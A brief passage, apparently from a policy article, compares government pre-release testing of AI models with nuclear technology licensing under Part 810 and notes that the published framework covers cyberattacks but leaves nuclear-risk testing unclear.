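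This system is stronger than nuclear technology licensing in one respect, because government testers can examine an AI model directly before its release, while Part 810 relies heavily on companies to report their own activities. But the published parts of the policy focus on cyberattacks. Unless the government releases the framework, outsiders can't tell whether a model must also pass a test for nuclear risks, or what would happen if it failed.
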